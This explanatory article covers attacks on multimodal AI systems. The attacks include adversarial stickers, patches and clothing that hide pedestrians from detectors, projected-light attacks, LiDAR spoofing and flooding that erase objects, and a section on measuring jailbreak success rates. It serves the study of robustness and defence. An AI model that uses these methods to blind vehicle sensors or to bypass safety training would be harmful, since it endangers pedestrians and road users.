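# Security and trustworthiness of AI systems that combine language, vision and spatial sensing

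## What is a multimodal AI system, and when is it secure and trustworthy?

A multimodal AI system takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, and processes them together. For machines that move among people, the most important inputs are text, camera images and spatial measurements (readings of distance, shape, motion or position). A phone assistant that answers questions about a photograph is multimodal, and so is a car that steers by cameras and laser range-finding. In *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence*, Liang (2026) extends the list to touch, smell, medical signals and the movements of wildlife, but notes that AI has advanced mainly in text, vision and audio.

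Such systems make ordinary mistakes, and people can also cause mistakes on purpose. Adversarial machine learning studies the deliberate kind. Some of its early work, in 2004, concerned spam filters. In 2013, research groups around Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found how to compute small changes to an input that change a model's answer. An input altered for this purpose is called an adversarial example. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. Until recently, most attacks and defences in that literature dealt with a single modality, and the taxonomy lists the resilience of multimodal models as an open problem.

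### How images and measurements enter a language model

A language model works on short pieces of text called tokens and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. A network called a transformer passes the whole sequence of vectors through many layers. Each layer updates every vector with information from others in the sequence, and the model uses the output of the last layer to compute the next token.

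A vision-language model adds an image encoder in front of a language model. The usual encoder cuts the image into square patches, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, and a further step converts these vectors to the form that the language model expects for words. The 196 image vectors then go into the same sequence as the vectors of the user's question, and the transformer processes them all in the same way. Nothing in the arithmetic marks one vector as an observation and another as an instruction, so the model can keep the two apart only if it learned to do so in training.

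Other sensors can be added in the same way. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form. Each modality i has its own encoder Eᵢ, which maps raw input into a shared space Z of vectors with d numbers each. Decoders Dⱼ then map points in Z to whatever the vehicle needs, such as 3D boxes around objects or a driving command. In the proposed system, software projects laser measurements onto the camera image, fills the gaps to get a depth value across the image, and divides the image and depth values together into visual tokens. A separate encoder handles the driver's requests, and one transformer processes the text and visual tokens together. The design is meant to keep a usable view of the scene when the camera fails, but the paper reports no experiments and leaves verifying that the branches are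 independent to later work.

Many vehicles also carry components with a narrower job. An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. LiDAR times reflected laser pulses to produce a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces around the sensor. Radar uses reflected radio waves to measure distance, direction and relative speed, but it captures shape in less detail than LiDAR. A stereo camera has two lenses a fixed distance apart and calculates the depth of each part of the picture from the shift between the two views. A satellite positioning receiver provides its own location and the time, but no information about its surroundings.

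These outputs overlap only in part. Liang calls information redundant when two modalities share it, unique when only one has it, and synergistic when it emerges only from the combination. A parked van is redundant information because it appears in both the camera image and the point cloud. The wording of a temporary road sign is normally unique, since it reaches a vehicle through the camera alone. Whether "no deliveries before 9" matters is synergistic, because it depends on the sign, the clock and the customer's request together. For security, unique information deserves the most suspicion because it can't be checked against a second sensor.

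### A delivery vehicle and the people around it

One example of a multimodal AI system is a driverless delivery vehicle that works in a town. It has cameras, a LiDAR on the roof and a satellite positioning receiver. A detector finds people, cars and signs. A vision-language model reads the text on signs and parcels, takes requests from customers ("leave it behind the gate") and passes a goal to the planning software, which controls speed and steering. The company that runs the fleet buys the models from suppliers, updates them over a mobile network and stores some of the recordings.

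Outsiders can influence this vehicle at more points than they could influence an office computer:

| Way in | Who can use it | What they can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Anyone on the street | Stickers, posters, projected light, words on a sign |
| LiDAR | Anyone with a line of sight and the right equipment | False laser returns, objects with unusual shapes or surfaces |
| Satellite receiver | Anyone with a transmitter in range | False positioning signals, or noise that drowns the real ones |
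| Requests | Customers, and whoever gets hold of a customer's account | Text, speech, photographs |
| Training data and purchased models | Data suppliers, authors of web pages, model vendors | Misleading examples, a planted behaviour |
| Updates and the remote link | Someone who has broken into the operator or a supplier | Altered software, false commands, copies of recordings |

Only the last row requires a break-in in the usual sense. The cameras are meant to capture whatever is on the street, and the operator cannot restrict who or what appears there.

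### Security, safety and trustworthiness

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance released in January 2023 and now under revision, defines these words separately. Its chapter on terms, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines a system as secure if it maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. For the delivery vehicle, confidentiality covers customers' addresses, footage of people's front doors and the model itself. Integrity means the vehicle's perception and decisions follow from the real scene and from legitimate requests. Availability means the vehicle can do its job even when an attacker wants it to stop.

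NIST counts adversarial examples among the common security concerns, although the phrase about unauthorised access fits them poorly, since someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign has not accessed anything. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system perform against its intended objectives and in line with the attacker's, which includes adversarial examples. A vehicle on a public road needs to be secure in this wider sense. For generative models, their taxonomy adds misuse, in which a user gets round the developer's restrictions.

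Safety concerns harm, whatever the cause. NIST, using wording from an international standard, defines a safe system as one that does not, "under defined conditions", endanger life, health, property or the environment. An engineer can define conditions such as rain, darkness and worn tyres and test a vehicle in each, but an attacker can look for a condition that nobody defined.

Trustworthiness includes more than security. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. It does its intended job correctly and keeps doing it (validity and reliability); it is safe; it is secure and recovers from mishaps; someone answers for it, and people can find out what it did (accountability and transparency); people can learn how and why it reached a result; it protects privacy; and it treats people fairly, with harmful bias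 kept in check. Validity and reliability are the basis for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency bear on all of them. NIST calls trustworthiness a social concept that is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" and leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment. The list may change because, according to a notice on the framework's online edition, the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Fairness seems the most likely to be affected.

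The delivery vehicle can have any of these properties and lack another. If the operator encrypts every link, checks every update and keeps intruders out, but the detector often misses wheelchair users at dusk, the vehicle resists attackers and is still dangerous. A vehicle that moves at walking pace and stops at the slightest doubt may never hurt anyone, but a few people with cardboard boxes can immobilise the fleet for an afternoon, which is a failure of availability. A thief who copies its delivery records has breached confidentiality without physically endangering anyone. A third operator might run a safe and secure fleet with a language model that misunderstands customers with certain accents, and keep no log to show why a parcel went astray. NIST gives the similar example of a system that is highly secure but unfair.

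Improving one of these properties can also weaken another. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, is one of the better defences for image models, but Vassilev and colleagues report that it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Hardening the pedestrian detector against printed patterns may therefore make it miss slightly more ordinary pedestrians. The taxonomy describes this trade-off as a frontier. Up to a certain point, a designer can improve robustness without reducing accuracy, but beyond it, improving either one reduces the other. The right balance depends on the use, and NIST does not recommend how much risk to accept.

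### Threat models

Whether the vehicle is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and access. The goals correspond to the violations above. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish between control of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, and the inputs to the finished model, and just the ability to send queries and see the answers.

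Their scheme treats every modality the same way and classes LiDAR data as images. This works in theory because a point cloud, like a photograph, is an array of numbers. In practice, attackers control the inputs in different ways. Someone with access to an image file can edit individual pixels, while someone on a pavement with a printed sheet needs an attack that still works when distance, angle and light change. Attacking LiDAR requires different equipment again. A threat model for a physical system has to specify which kind of control the attacker has.

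Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and, in NIST's strict definition, the training data, and can calculate directly which change to an input will push the output furthest in the desired direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the results. One method is to query the model repeatedly and estimate from the results which change would work best. The better recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to defeat a classifier. Another method is to build a substitute model, develop a white-box attack on it and use the same altered input against the target. This often works because models for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

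White-box tests assume an unusually well-informed attacker so that researchers can find out how a system holds up in the worst case. A proper test also lets the attacker know about the defences. Such knowledge is more plausible for the delivery vehicle than for a model on a company's own servers, because an attacker might buy or steal a vehicle and take its computer apart. Most real attackers probably go to less trouble. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose study the NIST taxonomy summarises, found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

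A system can resist every attacker in its threat model and still fail against one outside it. Widely used cryptography comes with formal proofs that hold under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues find no comparable proofs for the machine-learning methods in common use, and they say people adopt most defences because they appear to work. They also cite a result showing that if a language model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating, which implies that a system can be called secure only as of a given date.

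A draft successor to the taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) by Hamin and four co-authors, is open for comment until December 18, 2026. NIST (2026) says the new edition focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which are models that take actions as well as give answers. The institute now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### Attack success rate

Researchers in this field report most results as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this percentage leaves unspecified. Its examples are jailbreaks, inputs a user gives a model to make it do what its safety training forbids, but the argument also applies to attacks that use stickers or lasers.

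A jailbreak method's measured success rate depends on how many attempts it gets at each request. One published comparison gave a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an established one, both against the same version of Meta's Llama 2. With the established method, the researchers had generated one response to each harmful request. With the new one, they had generated 392 responses per request, picked the most promising and judged whether it was harmful. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A method that succeeds on only 1% of attempts therefore has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and put each one 50 times to a smaller Llama 2 model, with no jailbreak and with the model set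 to give highly random responses. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had reached 88%, though success was measured slightly differently.

The formula can convert a rate per attempt into a rate per scenario only if one knows how the chance of success varies from one scenario to the next. For example, if the average is 1% per attempt and every scenario has that same chance, at least one of 392 attempts succeeds in 98% of scenarios, but if attempts always succeed in one scenario in a hundred and never in the rest, that share is 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their own runs. As they made the model's output more random, the average success rate per attempt stayed near 20% until the most extreme settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts kept rising.

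For a vehicle, an attack's success rate on single camera frames can overstate or understate its effect on driving. Suppose a sticker makes the detector miss a stop sign in 5% of frames, and the vehicle records 60 frames as it approaches. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing the sign at least once would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, and the chance of missing it in all 60 would be practically zero. The attack would then almost never work if the vehicle brakes as soon as it detects the sign in one frame, but would nearly always work if a single missed frame can make the planner drop the sign. Real frames are not independent, because each looks much like the one before, so a sticker that works in one frame is likely to work in the next. Finding out whether the attack works therefore requires testing the vehicle's whole approach to the sign.

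Measuring attack success also requires a judge to decide which attacks succeeded. In jailbreak studies the judge is often another model, and its errors affect the measured success rate. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, only because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system. The test requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics in a well-known set would clearly break the developer's rules if fulfilled.

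Physical tests also raise the problem of judging whether an attack succeeded. Success could reasonably mean that the detector missed the sign or that the vehicle drove through the junction, and the first can happen many times without the second. Vassilev and colleagues describe results across the field as routinely incomparable because papers use different assumptions and methods. Two laboratories may report success rates of 80% and 40% for the same weakness if one counted frames and the other counted drives.

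## How can a camera-based system be made to misread a scene?

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each value is one of 256 brightness levels. To make a camera-based system misread a scene, an attacker has to change some of these numbers so that the model gives a different answer, ideally without a person noticing. The attacker can find such a change with nearly the same calculation that is used to train the model.

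### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

During training, a computer adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss. For a classifier the loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so it is near 0 when the model is confident and right and grows as p shrinks. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to make the loss grow. If x is the image, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss, the attacker looks for the change d that will

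maximise L(f(x + d), y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e.

The bound e keeps ‖d‖, the size of the change, small. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a bound of 8/255 lets every value in the image move by up to 8 grey levels. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a bound on it allows a large change in a few places or a tiny one everywhere. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, so the computer minimises the loss on that label instead.

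Nobody could try all the possible changes to 150,528 values, but the gradient makes that unnecessary. It is a list with one entry per value, showing how fast the loss rises as that value rises, and a computer gets the whole list from a single backward pass through the network. For a small change, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each value's change times its gradient entry. Under an L∞ bound, that sum is largest when every value moves by the full e in the direction that its entry indicates:

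d = e × sign(gradient).

This one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, works because many tiny effects add up. Suppose the gradient entries have an average size of 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Moving one value by one grey level then raises the loss by about 0.00004. If the approximation holds that far, moving all 150,528 values raises the loss by about 5.9, which would cut the probability of the correct label from nearly 100% to about 0.3%.

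The approximation gets worse as the change grows, so stronger attacks take many small steps. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the usual method, in which the attacker takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, cuts back any value that has moved more than e from the original, computes a new gradient and repeats.

### Why an attack on one model often works on another

An attacker uses one model's gradient to alter an image, but the altered image often fools other models that have learned similar boundaries between categories. It is less clear why those boundaries are similar even where people see no difference. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, write that there is no widely accepted explanation of why adversarial changes work at all. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, attribute their effect to "non-robust" features,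 which an imperceptible change can alter. If a faint texture separates two kinds of sign in the training photographs, several models may learn to rely on it, and an attacker who alters the texture to fool one model will also fool the others.

Attackers can make a pattern more likely to fool an unfamiliar model by optimising it against several models at once, so that it doesn't depend on the quirks of any one. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, did this with an adversarial patch, a pattern that covers part of an object. They optimised the patch on two object detectors, then pasted it digitally into a standard set of photographs to test a third detector, SSD. They measured performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding the right objects in the right places.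 SSD scored 56.89 with a plain grey patch over the objects and 32.08 with the adversarial one. When SSD was one of the two detectors used in the optimisation, its score fell to 21.00. The attack without access to SSD therefore lowered its score by about 70% as much as the attack with access, so operators can't rely on keeping a model secret to protect it.

### From image files to physical objects

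A printed pattern has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. It also loses detail because the printer can't reproduce every colour and neighbouring dots blur together. A change of a few grey levels rarely survives these effects. In most physical attacks, the attacker therefore drops the bound e and uses a visible pattern confined to a limited area.

To make the pattern p survive, they optimise it for many viewing conditions at once:

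maximise the average, over conditions t, of L(f(A(x, p, t)), y).

Here A(x, p, t) is the image of scene x with pattern p in it under conditions t. In a method called expectation over transformation, the computer picks distances, angles and brightness levels at random, calculates the gradient for each and adjusts the pattern along the average gradient. Attackers often add penalties for unprintable colours and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

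Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, measured how much the averaging matters. They used a projector to cast a faint pattern on objects, then photographed them from viewpoints not used in the optimisation. A pattern optimised for one viewpoint caused a wrong label in 50.7% of trials. The rate rose to 68.5% with five viewpoints, 79.3% with nine and 90.9% with eighteen.

Attackers can fool an object detector in more ways than a classifier. They can make it mislabel an object, miss it, or report one that isn't there. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes posters that blend into the road surface and make detectors detect an obstacle. For the delivery vehicle, missing a pedestrian is a safety problem, while detecting one who isn't there is an availability problem. Printed stripes can also distort depth estimates, printed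 words can act as instructions to a language model, and printed patches can misdirect a robot.

### Signs, patches and clothing

The best-known physical attacks are on road signs. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues used the averaging approach to design black and white stickers that made a classifier misread a real stop sign. Chen and colleagues did something similar with whole printed stop signs, which a detector consistently mistook for other objects, according to Gupta and Passerone.

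Stickers across the face of a sign are easy to spot, so researchers have more recently tried to hide them. Ji and colleagues put the whole pattern in a thin ring along the sign's edge, which on average covers less than 10% of the image, and match its colour and texture to the background. On 265 digital images of signs, the best success rates on four classifiers ranged from 80% to 92%. These were the best of 100 rounds of optimisation with full access to each model, so they show what is possible more than what is typical. For the physical test, the researchers photographed A4 printouts with a phone and cropped the pictures before passing them to the classifiers. The test therefore leaves out the step in which a vehicle has to find the sign in the street.

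A printed patch can hide a person from an object detector. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian wore a sheet of A4 paper on the chest while a car approached at about 7 km/h. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the paper was blank, but missed them completely when the patch was printed on it. The test was simple and run at about walking pace, though a delivery vehicle in a pedestrian street may drive no faster.

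A printed pattern on clothing can cover the whole body, so it still works when the wearer turns round, unlike a pattern on a sheet of paper. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, optimised a pattern on a 3D model of a person seen from many angles, printed it on cloth and had the cloth made into a shirt and trousers. Two people wore the clothes and turned in circles in front of a camera. In 96.09% of the frames, the widely used detector Faster R-CNN failed to draw a sufficiently accurate and confident box around the wearer. The pattern was least effective from the side, where the camera sees less of it.

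Zhang and colleagues did not try to make their clothes look ordinary, but *AdvTiles* (2026) uses a pattern that resembles military camouflage and reports success rates above 90% at most viewing angles. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect on the same detectors, so the result doesn't come from the wearer blending into the background. In trials with five volunteers, the clothing in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) evaded detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one.

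These success rates count frames or images, not drives. Laboratory detectors may also behave quite differently from the software in cars on sale.

### Projected and reflected light

An attacker can make a camera-based system misread a sign by shining light on it, which leaves no mark and can be switched off. Some of these attacks need almost no equipment. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80. Other attacks exploit differences between cameras and eyes. Many cameras record an image line by line, so a fast-flickering LED can add coloured stripes to the picture while people see steady light. Retroreflective patches look harmless by day and disrupt sign recognition only when a vehicle's headlights strike them at night. *SwitchPatch* (2025) cites an attack that uses sound to disturb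 a camera's motion sensors, which blurs the image and causes objects to be misclassified.

Projectors allow finer control. In the main test of *VIPA*, which used five scenes, three classifiers and 20 new viewpoints per scene, the projected pattern caused a wrong label in 74.9% of trials and the attacker's chosen label in 32.0%. Two earlier projector methods caused wrong labels in 58.3% and 56.9%. A higher figure of 90.9% came from three other scenes, so the choice of object and background evidently matters a good deal. The average colour difference was about 1.6 on a standard scale. According to Ji and colleagues, only experts under strict conditions notice differences between 1 and 2.

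The conditions favoured the attacker, though. Han and colleagues list distances for only one set-up, in which the camera was about 70 cm from the object. The object had to stay still throughout, the computer needed about 45 to 60 minutes per scene, and dark surfaces absorbed too much of the light for the method to work well. A fixed camera watching a fixed object, such as a parcel scanner in a depot, seems a more realistic target than a moving vehicle.

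Most light attacks have targeted conventional image networks, often ones that recognise signs. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) extends these attacks to vision-language models, using spots of light with carefully chosen shapes and colours. Earlier tests of these models under changed lighting had mostly used edited image files.

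### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training process:

minimise, over the model's parameters, the average of [the maximum of L(f(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ e].

The inner part attacks the current model, and the outer part adjusts the parameters so that the model still gives the correct label. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits this formulation to Madry and colleagues. The procedure is slow because, with a ten-step attack, each update of the model takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

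Measuring a defence's benefit is hard because the defence can make gradients useless to an attacker without making the model's answers any more stable. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, and the model looks robust until someone tries a different method. This is called gradient masking. To detect it, RobustBench, the standard public ranking, runs the same set of white-box and black-box attacks, called AutoAttack, on every model. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after these attacks. It is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, since a better attack could only lower it.

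Amini and colleagues set the current records in 2024. They took models that had already been through adversarial training and added a filter that replaces small variations in the network's internal signals with their average. Their theory was that attackers exploit those variations, while ordinary recognition hardly depends on them. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the RobustBench models with ordinary ones and found that Amini and colleagues' models still led in July. The test sets are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with tiny images in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet, with larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

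| Test set | Largest change to any value | Robust accuracy of the leading model | Its accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, the most robust model misreads about 21% of the images without any attack, and changes of at most four grey levels make it misread roughly another 17%. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, which could mean progress has become difficult or researchers have moved on to other problems.

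The last two columns make the accuracy lost to robustness look larger than it is, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures. Bunzel therefore compared robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, so an operator loses accuracy even when nobody is attacking the system.

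Training a detector to resist small changes also protects it only partly against visible patterns. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Faster R-CNN that had been adversarially trained with changes of up to 4/255. Clothes designed for the undefended detector succeeded against it in only 5.47% of frames, but clothes designed for the hardened detector itself succeeded in 76.56%. Testing only the first set of clothes would therefore have overstated the protection.

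The other defences in the study did no better. Some blur or mask suspicious regions of the image, and others limit unusually strong signals inside the network. One set of clothes, optimised against three versions of the detector together, succeeded in at least 64.84% of frames against each of the nine defences. Two defences that look for a patch did not change the success rate of any of the clothes, presumably because they failed to recognise a whole outfit as a patch. In a separate digital test, one of the signal-limiting defences worked against a patch of the usual size but not against one with sides 50% longer.

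### What a certificate can guarantee

Every defence described so far could be broken by a better attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. RobustBench cites 2019 work by Cohen and colleagues on randomised smoothing as an example.

A smoothed classifier adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, on the scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label. If an attacker shifts the image by d, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it but still overlaps the old cloud, and the size of the overlap limits the damage. In the worst case, the probability of the top label falls to

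Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖₂/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖d‖₂ is the L2 size of the change. The label can't change while this probability is above one half, which is the case for every change smaller than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the certified radius R is about 1.16. In practice, the system can only estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies of the image. It therefore uses a cautious lower value and gives the guarantee with a chosen level of confidence. It must also run the classifier many times for each image, which is awkward for a vehicle that receives dozens of frames a second. Noise with σ = 0.5, half the range from black to white, also makes any picture harder to recognise.

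A radius of 1.16 permits only small changes to an image. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it allows each to change by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is roughly three quarters of a grey level. It is too small to cover turning a single pixel from black to white, which changes three values by 1 each and so has an L2 size of √3, or about 1.73. A 32 × 32 pixel patch that changes each of its values by half the range has an L2 size of about 28. Certifying against that patch at the same p would require a σ of about 12, and noise that strong would make the image unrecognisable.

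Patch certificates instead assume that the attacker can change the pixels in one region arbitrarily, but that the region can't exceed a stated size. One method classifies one narrow vertical strip of the image at a time and takes a vote over all strip positions. Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide, each strip is 19 pixels wide and a strip starts at every column, wrapping round at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 strips. Each of those 50 votes could switch from the leading label to the runner-up, and each switch narrows the lead by two. If the leading label is more than 100 votes ahead, no patch of that width can change the result, whatever its pattern or position.

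This guarantee covers the kind of sticker that randomised smoothing can't, but a classifier limited to a strip of 19 pixels misses much of what makes an object recognisable. It therefore makes more mistakes on ordinary images, and many correct answers won't have the lead in votes that the guarantee requires. The size limit also excludes full-body clothing and light projected across a whole scene. A distant stop sign may be only 30 pixels wide in the delivery vehicle's camera image, so a patch within the certified size could cover it completely. No method of counting votes could then recover the sign, because none of it would appear in the image.

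## How can LiDAR, radar and other spatial sensors be deceived?

A sticker on a stop sign changes how the sign looks, but it doesn't change the sign's distance or shape. A vehicle can measure both with LiDAR, which converts the delay of each laser echo into a distance:

distance = c × delay ÷ 2.

Here c is the speed of light, and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An echo from 20 metres away takes about 133 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to return. If an attacker makes the sensor register it 67 nanoseconds later, the point appears 10 metres further away.

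Spoofing means feeding a sensor false signals that it processes as real measurements. An injection attack adds points to the point cloud where there is no object, so a vehicle may brake unnecessarily. A removal attack erases or scatters the points on a real object, so the vehicle may drive into it.

### Injecting a phantom object

In the first published LiDAR spoofing attack, in 2015, researchers sent the sensor's own pulses back to it after a delay. If the attacker's device is at distance D and returns each pulse after a time τ, the false echo arrives 2D/c + τ after the LiDAR fired, and the LiDAR calculates a distance of D + cτ/2. A device that only responds to pulses can't make τ negative, so the phantom object never appears closer than the device. To place a phantom 20 metres from the vehicle with a device 50 metres away, the attacker would have to send the false echo 200 nanoseconds before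 the pulse arrived.

First-generation LiDARs are vulnerable to synchronised attacks because they scan in a fixed pattern. An attacker who detects some of the pulses can work out when the next ones will come and fire their own early. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) describes how these attacks grew from injecting about 10 false points in 2017 to 200 in 2020, which was enough to make object detectors report something that wasn't there. The paper's own attack used better optics and electronics to inject more than 6,000 points, in the shape of a car, a person and written text.

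Nearly all earlier experiments used the same sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. When Sato and colleagues tested nine LiDARs, they could inject a shape of their choice only into the VLP-16.

### Timing randomisation, fingerprinting and flooding

Many newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses at random, so an attacker can't predict when the next one will come. Some also use pulse fingerprinting. They send pulses in pairs, change the gap from pair to pair, and accept an echo only if it has the right gap. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, but the features also block synchronised attacks.

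Removing an object takes less precision than creating a fake one. In a high-frequency removal attack, the attacker doesn't need to know the LiDAR's timing, and floods the sensor with pulses at a much higher rate than its own. A LiDAR normally keeps the strongest peak it receives for each direction, and during the attack that peak is almost always one of the attacker's. The measured distances become random, so the object appears as scattered points. In the nine-LiDAR study, this method removed more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 × 10 metres, enough to hide five cars.

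Fingerprinting makes flooding harder. If the LiDAR accepts any gap between pulses within a tolerance a, and the attack pulses come at intervals of b, the chance that one of them fits is about a/b, and a fit is certain once b is smaller than a. Firing faster helps the attacker, but it also overheats the laser and weakens its pulses until the real echoes are stronger. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues avoided this by firing at the highest rate only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide, so the laser could cool the rest of the time. In laboratory tests on two LiDARs with fingerprinting, this method removed 100% of the targeted points on one and 96% on the other, compared with at most about 20% for ordinary flooding.

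A manufacturer could make the fingerprint more complex by adding pulses to each measurement, but doubling the pulses would double the average laser power, which may harm people's eyes. Dividing the same power among more pulses would shorten the sensor's range.

### Attacking a moving car

Before 2025, no published LiDAR spoofing attack had worked on a vehicle going faster than about 5 km/h. Sato and colleagues put their device beside a private road, with a pedestrian standing 10 metres from it. A person then drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards the device and pedestrian at 10 to 60 km/h. The device located the LiDAR by detecting its laser light and began the attack from up to 110 metres away. The equipment cost about $14,000.

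They tested ordinary flooding on a Livox Horizon, a newer LiDAR that isn't among the three models with fingerprinting they identified, and adaptive flooding on a Hesai AT128, which is. These are the results at 60 km/h, from four runs with each sensor:

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: pedestrian detected without attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: pedestrian detected without attack |
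|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

A car needs about 20 metres to brake to a stop from 60 km/h, plus the distance it covers before the brakes go on. On the Horizon, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely from 70 metres down to 20, a distance the car covers in three seconds at that speed. The AT128 results are harder to interpret because at 20 to 30 metres, where the attack succeeded half the time, the detector already missed the pedestrian half the time without any attack. The clearest evidence that adaptive flooding works on the road comes from beyond 50 metres, where the detector found the pedestrian every time without the attack.

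Sato and colleagues also used the open-source driving software Autoware to control a small research vehicle with a first-generation LiDAR. The vehicle hit an inflatable car that the attack hid from the LiDAR, at speeds of up to 5 km/h. It also stopped for a phantom wall at speeds of up to 15 km/h and stayed there as long as the attack lasted. These tests show that the software acts on false LiDAR data, and the 60 km/h tests show that an attacker can keep a laser aimed at a fast-moving car. No test combined high speed, automated driving and a LiDAR with fingerprinting. The attack also assumes a straight, flat road and a known sensor height, and commercial vehicles may have their own defences.

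### Recovering a scene from a flooded sensor

Flooding leaves an unusual pattern of random points, so it should be fairly easy to detect. A vehicle that detects the attack can slow down, but it still can't sense what is in front of it. The true echoes still reach the sensor, however. A LiDAR records how the incoming light varies over time (the full waveform) but normally discards this record after picking the strongest peak.

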